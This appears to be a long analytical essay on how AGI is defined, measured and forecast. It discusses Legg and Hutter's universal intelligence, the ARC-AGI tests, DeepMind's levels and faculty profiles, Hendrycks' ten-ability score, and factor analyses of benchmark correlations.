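The mark for human-level intelligence shifts because people revise it when machines reach it. Mastery of chess once seemed a pinnacle of human intellect, but after computers achieved it, people decided it wasn't enough. The computer scientist John McCarthy reputedly complained, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Some of this revision was reasonable, because people had expected a machine that played superb chess to be good at other things too, and learned that it might not be. Genewein and colleagues mention that the mark also moves because better tools and education make people more capable. A forecaster can deal with both problems by writing down the tasks and the human comparison group in advance.

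The comparison is vague partly because it is unclear how to weigh strengths against weaknesses, as in the invented example, and partly because it is unclear which human to use. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and that there is no fixed budget of resources for comparing them with a machine. An accountant with a spreadsheet and a free afternoon performs much better than the same accountant with a pencil and ten minutes. Genewein and colleagues choose today's median person as the standard, but they still have to say which tasks count.

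Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why, in principle, humans should be the standard rather than apes, since apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling. Humans learn languages easily, but they find abstract logic hard and have very little working memory, so a scale based on human abilities gives high scores for whatever one species happens to do well.

The complaint is a good argument against treating the human level as a natural landmark of intelligence, but a weaker one against many forecasts. Someone predicting how AI will affect employment has reason to compare it with people, because people hold the jobs.

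### Savant systems and strange intelligence

Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, draws the argument's most direct consequence for forecasting. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) had already used "savant" for any computing system that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator. Schneider applies the word to large language models because of faults such as routinely making up answers, even though they can discuss almost any subject and many handle images and sound as well as text.

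Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a system that behaves just like a normal human on cognitive tasks. She argues that language models will probably never become one. They already write and retrieve information much faster than people, so designers would have to make them worse to match a human, and have no reason to do so. Designers do have reasons to fix the models' faults, so a savant system could improve until it was superintelligent without ever having been humanlike.

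This matters because of what Schneider calls the Standard View, on which AGI comes first and then rapidly improves itself into superintelligence. People might then have only one chance to ensure that a superintelligent system shared their values. Schneider accepts the danger but not the order of events. People who wait for humanlike AI before they start preparing could wait forever, and so "miss a phenomenon right before our eyes".

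Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with the warning but point out that it doesn't refute the idea of a single scale. Hikers can take different paths up a mountain, but all who reach the top pass the three-quarter mark. Similarly, an AI could pass the human level overall with a mixture of strengths and weaknesses very unlike a human's. Their own view is more radical, because they deny that intelligence has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

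So a forecaster can take Schneider's advice and still place intelligence on one scale. Genewein and colleagues, who include Shane Legg, do roughly this. They defend a continuum of intelligence, measured in theory by average performance across all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. But they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already, and they allow that AI systems' abilities and progress may both be jagged. Neither they nor Schneider would advise waiting for a machine that resembles a person.

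Chilson and Schwitzgebel would drop the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence because they think every intelligence is narrow in some ways and general to some degree, with no sharp break between the two. They propose the terms "familiar" and "strange" intelligence instead. An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it resembles human intelligence, either in how it acts or in the mechanisms that produce its actions. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI's is the strangest so far. The terms describe similarity to humans without ranking how intelligent anything is.

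Schwitzgebel's October 2023 blog post *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* describes Chilson's suggestion to give up the scale that runs from subhuman to superhuman. One of the post's examples is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which beat a world champion four games to one in 2016. It won with some moves that experts found bizarre, and in the game it lost it made mistakes typical of simple computer programs.

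"Strange" seems an accurate description, but it doesn't help much with forecasting. Someone who learns that a system is strange should expect it to fail where a person wouldn't, but can't tell which tasks it will master next year. The term also doesn't name an event that a forecaster could date. Chilson and Schwitzgebel do make one broad prediction, that people will probably keep some advantages over AI for as long as the two have different architectures. They therefore consider Schneider's uneven "hyperintelligence", a category that includes savant systems, much more likely than a machine that outperforms people at virtually everything.

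### When one system is better at everything

Some comparisons don't require deciding how much each ability counts. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander says that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, because he would beat her at weightlifting, boxing and any other test of strength. But whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no objective answer, since one might win at boxing and the other at lifting weights.

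If one system scores at least as high as another on every item, it also scores at least as high on any weighted average with no negative weights, and on the geometric and harmonic means. In the ratings that Fourati used, GPT-5 equals or beats its predecessor GPT-4 on every component, so no reweighting can put GPT-4 ahead. The size of the lead still depends on the method. GPT-5 scores about twice as high by the ordinary average (58% to 27%), and more than three times as high by Fourati's preferred measure (24% to 7%).

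Chilson and Schwitzgebel are therefore wrong if they mean that a rival model can reverse any comparison. They nearly admit this when they say chess machines are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

The reply helps much less, though, with the comparison that AGI forecasts depend on. Today's AI and people are like Tyson and Schwarzenegger, in that each is ahead on some tests. Dominance also still depends on a list of tasks. Adding one task at which people do better ends it, and there is no obvious point at which to stop adding. A forecaster who settles for "virtually all" tasks has to weight them again. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* illustrates a superintelligence with a diagram of 20 domains, and the machine doesn't exceed human performance in three of them, so somebody has to judge that those three aren't important enough to matter.

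Disagreement shrinks before one system is better at everything. In the invented example, the human stays ahead only if the third family of tasks has more than about 45% of the weight. That threshold rises to 62% when the AI's score on that family reaches 40, and to 87% when it reaches 55. By then few people would defend a weighting that favours the human. A forecaster could reasonably predict the period that starts when the AI is ahead on the first plausible weighting and ends when it is ahead on nearly all of them. The argument against a single scale is strongest during that period.

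### When abilities rise together

Weights also matter little if systems that do well at one thing tend to do well at the others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say a single scale discards a huge amount of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak".

Alexander defends the concept of intelligence by arguing that all ordinary concepts are "bundles of useful correlations". Among people, verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, have a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is close to the 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands, and people still find "strength" a meaningful concept. He says they should abandon it if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength and neither helped anyone win fights.

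Shared causes explain such correlations. Good health strengthens both arms, and Alexander argues that a larger neural network with more training data improves at many tasks together. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq*, agrees that computing power and data may be shared causes in AI, but argues that the concept of intelligence still has to be broken up for AI models because they consist of several distinct functions. The statistics partly support both views. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single factor explains most of the variation in AI test scores, but its share fell from 92% to 77% as average scores rose.

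Even a perfect correlation between task scores among AI systems wouldn't show where people belong on the scale. Suppose that on the three families of tasks, one model scores 60, 50 and 5, its successor scores 80, 72 and 12, and the next scores 95, 90 and 20. Every weighting puts the models in the same order. But the human with 60 on each family ranks below the third model if the families are weighted equally and above it if the last family counts for half. Strong correlations would therefore justify a forecast that next year's model will be more capable than this year's, but not a date for human-level AI unless people had roughly the same profile as the machines.

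The forecast of an intelligence explosion depends on correlations in another way. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers showed that the forecast doesn't need a general scale of intelligence. He replaces intelligence with two capacities. The first, G, is any capacity whose growth brings at least proportionate growth in the ability to create systems with G. Programming ability might be an example. The second, H, is something people care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning. The forecast requires the two to be correlated, so that a large enough increase in G always produces some increase in H.

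If people can build a system that exceeds them in G, that system can build a better one, and so on. If each generation is 10% better than the last, G grows a hundredfold in about 49 generations, and H rises with it unless something prevents this. AGI is not part of this reasoning. Chalmers adds that the process could in principle begin with a system well below the human level.

So the critics of the single scale have made the explosion forecast harder to support, but they haven't refuted it. A forecaster needs separate evidence that G correlates with each capacity of interest, and Chalmers warns that correlations found in humans may not hold in artificial systems. He thinks, for instance, that intelligence might correlate well with the capacity to calculate and less well with wisdom.

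Chalmers also notes that the argument for an intelligence explosion depends on the units. If it works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. A curve that rises ever more steeply on an ordinary axis can be a straight line on a logarithmic axis, though both axes rank the systems in the same order. A forecast of explosive growth therefore needs meaningful units, such as the hours it takes to write a working program, as well as a ranking.

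### Useful numbers with debatable weights

Economists forecast inflation indices that involve the same sort of choices. A consumer price index combines the prices of bread, rent, haircuts and thousands of other things into one number, and statisticians must decide what to include and how to average it. In Britain, the Retail Prices Index (RPI) uses an arithmetic mean at a stage where the Consumer Prices Index mostly uses a geometric one. This difference typically adds between half a percentage point and one point a year to RPI inflation. People still make sensible forecasts of both indices, and the British government uses the RPI to set payments on some of its bonds.

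A composite score can support forecasts even if people dispute how well it measures intelligence. If a group publishes a fixed set of AI tests and a fixed formula for combining the results, others can predict the score and later check it.

Price indices also have an advantage that a general intelligence score would lack, which is that their weights come from a purpose. To measure changes in the cost of living, statisticians weight each item by how much households spend on it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for something similar when they say that general intelligence is always relative to "the range of goals and environments of interest". A labour ministry could weight tasks by the wages that employers pay for them, and a security agency could weight them by the damage that misuse of AI might do. Each would have a defensible index, and the two might show AI overtaking people in different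 years. The argument rules out a third index, of intelligence in general, that could be used to determine which year was correct.

Another advantage is that rival price indices usually give similar results. They can differ by half a percentage point, which matters to a bondholder, but no reasonable formula would show falling prices in a year when another showed 10% inflation. In Fourati's calculations, by contrast, the same system is either more than halfway to human proficiency or nowhere near it, depending on the formula.

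An economist can predict that prices will rise by 3% next year without defining what price level counts as "high". But anyone who forecasts a date for AGI needs a threshold. A well-made index of intelligence can't determine that threshold, so the forecaster has to choose one and explain why people should act differently once AI has crossed it.

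## Attempts to define AGI so that it can be measured

An index of general intelligence with a well-chosen threshold would give forecasters something to predict, and researchers have made several serious attempts to build one. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formula covers every task a computer could set. François Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns. A team at Google DeepMind compares systems with skilled adults, and a group led by Dan Hendrycks adapts the tests psychologists give to people.

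### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", much as Chilson and Schwitzgebel do. They then make this definition mathematical by treating every task as an exchange of signals. The agent, which could be a program or a person, sends actions to the environment. The environment returns observations and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing.

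In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins in every round and the agent guesses how many will land heads, earning a dollar when it is right. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

The agent's overall score adds up its results in all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

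- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- E is the set of environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
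- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

The environments can't all have the same weight, because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they think intelligence includes a preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor. IQ tests reward the same preference. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should give 10 as the next number, although a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

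The formula separates narrow systems from general ones. Deep Blue does extremely well at chess, but chess has a small weight, and it would score little on anything else. Legg and Hutter conclude that it would score lower than a very basic learning program that records which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an imaginary agent that considers every possible environment and always picks the action with the greatest expected reward, but no computer could run it.

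An agent's score depends on the choice of reference machine, because an environment that has a short description on one machine may have a longer one on another. Legg and Hutter considered this harmless, because switching machines changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, and that number is small for reasonable machines. But complexity appears in the formula as an exponent, so even a few bits can matter. Suppose agent A earns 0.9 in environment X and 0.1 in environment Y, and agent B does the reverse. If X takes 10 bits to describe and Y takes 12, X has four times the weight, and A scores almost three times as high as B on the two together. On a machine where those lengths are swapped, B is ahead by the same margin.

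Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can push scores almost to either extreme. For any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, including "do nothing", they construct a reference machine that gives a very large weight to one environment. That environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the rule, but never pays any reward again once the agent breaks it. On the machine built for "do nothing", an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. They also show that an AIXI built for the wrong machine can score close to the minimum. They call the measure, which Hutter himself helped propose, "entirely subjective".

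This is an exact version of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim that every way of scoring intelligence has a rival that gives a very different answer. On an ordinary list of tasks, one system may be at least as good as another at everything, and then no weighting of the tasks ranks it lower. Leike and Hutter proved that this never happens across all computable environments when two agents behave differently. For each agent, some environment rewards the choice it makes where the two first differ and punishes the other agent's choice.

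Leike and Hutter agree that their strange machines are unnatural, and a defender can reply that nobody would choose them. But no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One proposal would allow only machines that can imitate a standard machine with a short program, though someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

People could not resolve a forecast stated in this measure even if they agreed on the reference machine. No program can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the formula is not straightforward. Nobody knows what a typical person would score, so we can't say which score represents human level or at which score anyone should act differently.

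A high score on a sensible machine would mean that a system does well in most simple environments, but it would be much weaker evidence of how well the system could do any particular complicated job. An environment that takes 100 more bits to describe than another has about 10³⁰ times less weight, so a system could master it with almost no effect on its score. The formula is most useful as a theoretical argument that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, which is how Genewein and colleagues use it.

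### Learning efficiency and the ARC-AGI tests

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it already knows, and the practice it gets, into skill at new tasks. If two students with the same background spend ten hours on an unfamiliar game, the one who plays better afterwards is more intelligent by this standard.

Chollet argues that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise it as much as they like by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice. A fair comparison therefore has to control for both. Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all intelligence on one absolute scale, arguing that a measure makes sense only for a stated range of tasks, and that the range people can assess is the human one. He means his definition to be useful, as Carnap thought an explication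 should be, and doesn't present it as the only correct one.

The ARC-AGI tests put this into practice. They require only knowledge that psychologists think people are born with or acquire very early, such as that objects persist, some things pursue goals, and small numbers can be added. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. People find this easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the first version, and that at least two untrained members of the public solved each task of the second.

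ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, so the player must discover the goal as well as the rules. The paper that introduced it, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists several things that an efficient learner might minimize, including data, time, computing power and risk, and uses the number of actions a player takes as a single measure of them all. To set the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

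Astra's two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. The gap was larger at low reasoning effort, with scores of 17.5% and 98.0%. In July, enabling two such settings had also tripled an earlier model's scores, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

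There is an argument for each figure. The human players could remember what they had just been thinking, which is a reason to let Astra do the same. But the standard harness is the same for every company's model, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it.

For a forecaster, ARC-AGI-3 is a great improvement on the universal measure, because anyone can look up the score. A forecasting question still has to specify the harness and the set of games. "Astra will score above 90%" is true with one harness and false with the other. Under the paper's definition, a system beats the test when it matches human efficiency on average across all the private games, but ARC Prize's scores for Astra come from a semi-private set.

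Projectibility is a bigger problem. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists scores for many models on all three versions.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | July 9 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | July 16 | 87.2% | 52.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July 24 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 (OpenAI) | September 2 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
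| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | November 5 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | November 17 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

In July, GPT-5.6 scored 8% on the third version, despite having nearly mastered the first two. Someone who knew only its results on the first two would have expected it to do well on the third. The list doesn't give the harness for each score, so some of the jump to GPT-6 may come from a change of software. But with the standard harness alone, Astra scored 62.7%, while GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% earlier in the year, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

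ARC Prize was also wrong about how efficiently AI would play. Before the launch, it thought that AI might solve the games but would need far more exploration than people do. With the more generous harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

If the test measured Chollet's kind of intelligence, this result would mean that Astra learns at least as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize doesn't claim that much. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. After Astra's result, its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Aguilera Briones had already suggested that the ARC tests may measure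 aptitude for one class of puzzle.

The test also doesn't fully match the definition behind it. Counting actions measures the experience a system needs once a game begins, but not the knowledge it brings from training. Chollet's 2019 paper says that systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes should not take it. A model trained on a large part of the internet brings a great deal of knowledge, even if none of it is about these games, so Astra's score doesn't establish how intelligent it is by Chollet's original standard. This objection follows from the paper, though Chollet doesn't make it about Astra.

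A perfect score also doesn't imply that anyone should do anything in particular. ARC Prize designs each version of its benchmark around things that people still do better than AI, so a forecast of when AI will master the latest version is a forecast of when ARC Prize will need a new one. The organization is now considering what the next version should test.

### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind proposed replacing the single threshold with a series of stages. They rate a system's performance separately from its generality, the range of tasks at which it reaches that performance. They took the idea of levels from the car industry, where a standard scale of driving automation helps people discuss progress and policy.

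| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early language program | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
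| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

The levels turn some disputes about the word "AGI" into differences of degree. Agüera y Arcas, who thinks the early language models were AGI, is talking about Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's definition, which is based on economically valuable work, to Virtuoso AGI, and think Competent AGI is closest to what most other people have meant. They also rate a system by what it can do rather than what people use it for, so laws or customs that keep AI out of a profession don't affect the rating.

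Competent AGI is a more demanding standard than it sounds because systems are compared only with adults who have the skill in question. A system's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of people fluent in English. A system that matched the median accountant at accounting, the median translator at translation, and so on for most cognitive tasks would have a far wider range of skills than any one person.

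The rating is hard to apply because it depends on performance at "most" tasks, and nobody has listed those tasks. Suppose there were 100 tasks and "most" meant more than half. A system at the 50th percentile on 51 tasks would be a Competent AGI even if it failed the other 49, but a system at the 49th percentile on all 100 would not. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that classifying systems unambiguously will require a standard set of tests.

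Others have objected that the framework has only two grades of generality, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel propose five. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds an intermediate category for systems that are general but expert in only some fields, such as medicine. Finer grades would better describe systems with uneven abilities, but they would give forecasters more boundaries to define.

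Morris and colleagues intend each level to have its own risks and advice on how people should work with the AI, and they say that Competent AGI may bring rapid social change. This makes the levels seem more relevant to decisions than Chollet's definition. However, a risk usually comes from a particular ability, and because a level only requires performance on "most tasks", two systems can be at the same level even if only one has that ability.

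In March 2026, DeepMind published a successor that Morris and Legg both worked on. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these building blocks.

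Evaluators would give a system a wide range of unpublished tasks for each faculty, and give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. The resulting profile would give the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. The profile has no total score, so evaluators don't have to decide whether memory matters more than reasoning. They would still have to combine the task results within each faculty, and Burnell and colleagues don't specify how.

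One profile they describe, a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties, could serve as a threshold for AGI. Few people would meet it. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. If scores followed a bell curve and each pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about one in eleven would. A forecaster who used this threshold would be predicting a system well beyond an average person, even though the word "median" suggests an average one.

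So far the paper profiles only imaginary systems, because good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are scarce. The harness is a problem here too. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including their built-in tools, but they point out that a system that looks up historical events online isn't showing that it remembers them.

They expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle with people, but they say researchers still have to demonstrate such links. Until then, low scores will be more informative than high ones, because a serious weakness in one faculty would show that a system lacks human generality, while ten good scores wouldn't show how useful it would be in any given job.

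### Ten abilities from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose ratings Fourati reworked, is the only one of these attempts to have produced a single AGI score for real models. Under its definition, an AI system is an AGI if it at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Its list of ten abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to go together in people. Each ability contributes up to 10 points, and 100% means AGI.

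| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each ability is divided into smaller tests. Reasoning, for example, includes 2 points for deduction, 4 for discovering rules, 2 for understanding what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to feedback. How the points are divided is also a choice, and here it means that a system that can't plan at all loses only one point in a hundred.

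Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are one of many reasonable options. Other weights change the totals a good deal. In the table below, the other abilities share the remaining weight equally.

| Weighting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, as published | 27% | 57% |
| 20% each for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics | 41% | 74% |
| 20% each for the three memory abilities | 24% | 44% |
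| 50% for long-term memory storage | 15% | 32% |

Another team has published very different weights based on the same psychological theory. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half the total to sensorimotor ability and splits the rest among quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. A system with no body can't score above 50% on that scale. GPT-5 would score about 39% if we used the closest of Hendrycks and colleagues' ratings for the four kinds of reasoning.

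None of this affects the AGI threshold, because a system scores 100% only if it has full marks on everything, whatever the weights, as long as each ability counts for something. The definition therefore avoids the problem that makes most composite scores arbitrary at the human level, but it sets a very high standard. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered every area tested, which many well-educated adults have not.

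The weights matter to anyone who uses the score to estimate how far away AGI is. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and a straight line through their published total scores reaches 100% in early 2029. Putting more weight on knowledge, writing and mathematics moves that date to mid-2027, and putting more weight on memory moves it to mid-2032, even though 100% means full marks on every ability in all three cases. Extrapolating each ability's rating separately gives no date for full marks on everything, because both models scored zero on long-term memory storage.

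*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) makes the same objection as Fourati, that the total score can hide a serious weakness, such as having no lasting memory. Hendrycks and colleagues share this worry and recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. They also compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, which fits poorly with a score that adds the parts together.

Two careful graders could disagree about a system's score. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks rather than fixing a set of questions, so that evaluators can use the best tests available and developers can't just train on the answers. They expect different people to produce their own estimates. Memory is the most likely source of disagreement, and it could change a score by up to ten points. Many systems cope with poor long-term memory by keeping notes or rereading very long records. Hendrycks and colleagues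 regard this as a workaround, while Brockman, in the interview about Astra, regarded it as a detail.

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues predicted that a score of 100% was unlikely within the next year. Their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relied on the original scores. Astra and its rivals would surely do better than GPT-5 on several abilities, but a forecast of AGI scores can't be resolved unless someone is willing to grade new models.

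It is also unclear what else a high score would indicate. The tests come from research on people, and a person's score on a memory test is some indication of their memory in daily life. Nobody has established that the same holds for AI. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier frameworks, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate.

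"A Definition of AGI" separately defines several other kinds of AI, including AI that can engineer a pandemic and AI that can carry out all AI research without human help, and says that some of these could arrive before AGI. It therefore doesn't present AGI as the point at which AI becomes dangerous. A health ministry worried about engineered viruses would do better to follow virology tests than the AGI score.

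## Whether AI test scores reveal a single general ability

Arguments about how to weight different abilities would matter less if AI systems that did well on one test nearly always did well on the others. Researchers have compared the scores of hundreds of language models and found that they correlate across tests, more strongly than people's scores do. It is harder to say why, or whether the pattern holds for tasks nobody has tested.

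### Correlations, components and factors

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no tendency to rise or fall together or in opposite directions, and −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on very different mental tests correlate positively. For example, someone with a large vocabulary is likely to be a little better than average at spatial puzzles. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

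Principal component analysis summarizes many scores with fewer numbers. The analyst gives each test a weight and adds up the weighted scores, choosing the weights so that the totals capture as much as possible of the variation between test-takers. These totals are the first component. The second component is another weighted sum, which captures as much as possible of the variation that remains. If k tests all have the same positive correlation r with one another, the first component's share of the variation is:

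share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

The first component's share of the variance is 1/12, or about 8%, for 12 unrelated tests and 81% for 12 tests that correlate with one another at 0.79. A large first component is therefore mostly another way of reporting a high average correlation, not separate evidence of a general ability.

Factor analysis, a similar method, separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test. In people, the general factor, which the term AGI echoes, accounts for about 40 to 50% of the variation in test scores. Percentages from the two methods are only roughly comparable.

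Neither method shows why the scores are correlated. Spearman suspected a single cause, a kind of "mental energy". In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that the same correlations could arise without a single cause, because different tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller processes. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills, and every test draws equally on 60 of them, picked at random. Any two tests will have about 36 skills in common, so their correlation will be about 0.6. The first component of a dozen such tests would account for about 63% of the variation, even though no general ability exists.

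A general factor may only summarize test scores, or it may reflect a mechanism that produces them. David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute applies this distinction to AI in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. For people, the evidence goes beyond correlations within one set of tests. Psychologists have designed separate sets whose general factors correlate above 0.95 with one another, and the general factor also predicts job performance and health. They still disagree about what causes it.

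### How closely the scores go together

In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac collected AI models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. The scores came from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Many of the 3,862 models were slightly altered copies of others, so the researchers removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The average correlation between tests was 0.73. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average correlation of 0.79 between 12 newer tests.

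Gignac and another researcher had earlier proposed that "AGI" should refer to this pattern of correlations and not to a human level of ability. General intelligence in people works this way, since the correlations appear among people with low scores as well as high ones. But under this definition AGI already existed among the modest models of 2024, so its arrival is no longer a question for forecasters. The correlations also describe a group of systems, so they can't show whether any particular one is an AGI. Ilić and Gignac called the general factor "artificial general ability" instead of intelligence, because the models might be showing what they had learned rather than an ability to solve new problems.

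Studies of newer models found a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI, and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. Zhu analysed a public leaderboard as of July 6, 2026, and found that the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, but only 96 had scores on all 12 tests.

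Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, checked whether the correlations hold only between similar tests. It sorted benchmarks into categories such as mathematics, coding and reasoning. The median correlation was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories, so a model's rank on coding tests is a good guide to its rank on mathematics tests.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham applied principal component analysis to a wider range of benchmarks, including tests of video understanding, computer use and running a simulated factory. The first component explained about half the variation in scores. Models scored high on the second if they were good at long computer tasks but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague recognized this pattern as Claude's. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's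 Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The second component was only on the border of what random data would produce, but it matches Anthropic's known focus on coding.

Burnham's tests were more varied than those in the other studies, and he had to estimate many missing scores from similar models' scores, so his figure of one half doesn't mean that the general factor weakened.

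Krakauer suggests that the general factor is weakening. His data cover 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, with 58% of the scores missing. On four tests of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. Krakauer links the fall to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering and stand out more on hard mathematics than on recall.

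The 92% comes from eight models and the 64% from four, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a change. Four unrelated tests taken by four models would typically produce a first component explaining about 60% of the variance by chance, so the later figure is almost no evidence of whether the general factor weakened.

| Study | Test-takers | Tests | Share of the largest component or factor |
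|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 66% |
| Burnham | Models with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% |
| Krakauer | 19 models with complete scores | 5 | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |

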